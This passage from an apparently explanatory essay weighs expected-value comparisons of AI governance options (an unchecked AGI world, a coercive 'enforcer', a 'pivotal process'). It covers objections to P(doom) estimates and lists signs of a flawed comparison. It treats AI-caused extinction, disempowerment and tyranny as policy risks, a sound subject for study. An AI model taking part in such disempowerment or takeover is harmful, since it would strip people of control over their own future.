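The formulas also assume that everyone values the outcomes in the same way. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger gambles with AI than humanity should. The enforcer's commander would have another reason to gamble. If the commander expects to be the one who captures the enforcer, and considers this as good as any other good future, then the enforcer is worth 0.87 to the commander and the break-even risk is only 13 per cent.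 A government that would control the enforcer could therefore sincerely recommend it at a level of danger where everyone else should refuse.

### Objections to expected value

Some people reject this way of deciding, however carefully anyone chooses the inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the numbers have no proper basis. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of many similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no record or tested theory for human extinction caused by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from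 0.25 to 12 per cent, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that better records would not help much. A trend in the deaths AI has already caused would describe today's systems, whereas the fear is about future ones.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible" that others interpret very differently. Numbers also let people track how opinions change as evidence arrives. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. By 11 February they had raised it to 70 per cent, and Russia invaded on the 24th. This is a good argument for forecasting unusual political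 events, but a weaker one for forecasting extinction, because nobody could check those forecasts.

Ranges are a better answer to the charge of invented precision. As *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains, a subjective probability expresses what an assessor believes given the available knowledge, and some risk scientists have suggested using intervals when that knowledge is poor. Suppose u is between 20 and 50 per cent and m is between 5 and 30 per cent, with the other inputs at their base values. The pivotal process is then better than the unchecked world throughout the range. The enforcer is better than the unchecked world in only part of it, so these inputs don't settle that comparison. In his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom likewise recommends not fixating too much on the specific numbers.

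The second objection is that a tiny probability of a vast loss can overwhelm everything else. Suppose an enforcer has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a future worth −1,000. That chance subtracts one point from the enforcer's value and makes it worse than extinction, whatever happens in the other 99.9 per cent of cases. But an opponent can equally imagine a future worth −1,000 in the unchecked world, and the comparison then depends on which tiny probability is larger. In one version of the economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the extinction risk is bounded by a parameter of one in a million, yet a planner acting for everyone would still give up a substantial share of consumption to remove it.

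Nobody could learn from experience which forecasters to trust on very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that the more accurate forecaster would get the higher score, judges would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

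The base case is much less exposed to this problem, because its probabilities range from 5 to 30 per cent and no outcome is worth less than 0. Anyone who includes an extreme outcome can give the result with and without it, so that readers can see whether the verdict depends on it. Ignoring all small probabilities would be a mistake, because small risks from many developers can add up to a large one.

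The third objection is that people have rights that nobody may trade for better odds. An enforcer might watch and coerce billions of people who never consented to it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and the belief that AGI will probably kill everyone is controversial. Defenders of an enforcer can answer that a developer who builds a dangerous AGI also imposes a risk of death on billions of people without their consent, and that governments already forbid people to enrich uranium at home. The uranium comparison is imperfect, since experiments have established how a nuclear weapon works.

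A person who believes in such rights can still use the calculation by first removing every option that violates them. Comparing the best remaining option with the best option overall shows how much is lost by following this principle. Suppose it rules out the enforcer but not the pivotal process. At a u of 40 per cent nothing is lost, because the process is the best option anyway. The loss is 0.07 at 60 per cent and 0.25 at 90 per cent. Someone who thinks the rights are absolute will accept any of these losses, but someone who thinks they give way in a sufficiently grave emergency has to decide how grave it must be.

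### Signs of a faulty comparison

A common mistake is to count the same danger twice. Many people quote a *P(doom)*, their personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it and that "doom" usually covers permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Suppose somebody's P(doom) is 30 per cent, including a 10 per cent chance of tyranny. The correct inputs are u = 0.2 and t = 0.1, which make the unchecked world worth 0.73, more than the base-case enforcer. Entering u = 0.3 and t = 0.1 counts the tyranny twice, which lowers the value to 0.63 and makes the enforcer look better.

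Several other signs suggest that a comparison is unreliable:

- It combines a high u with a low m and doesn't explain the difference.
- It includes the chance that a treaty never happens but assumes that somebody finishes the enforcer, or the reverse.
- It gives a single probability of extinction without the period, the assumptions about how people will use AI, or a definition of the outcome. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, two such estimates can differ because they describe different circumstances.
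- It treats a survey average as a measured frequency, although Saeri and colleagues warn that their own percentages only summarise experts' beliefs.
- It describes how horrible a tyranny would be but never says whether the enforcer makes one more likely.
- It gives a verdict without a break-even risk, so readers can't tell how far the inputs would have to move to reverse it.
- Its author would command the enforcer, or would profit from the absence of one, and the inputs all favour that side.
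- It answers a narrow question, and people then cite it on a broader one. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared this would happen to Bostrom's calculation, which the reader thought assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was isolating one part of a complicated ethical question and did not endorse that part as the whole answer.
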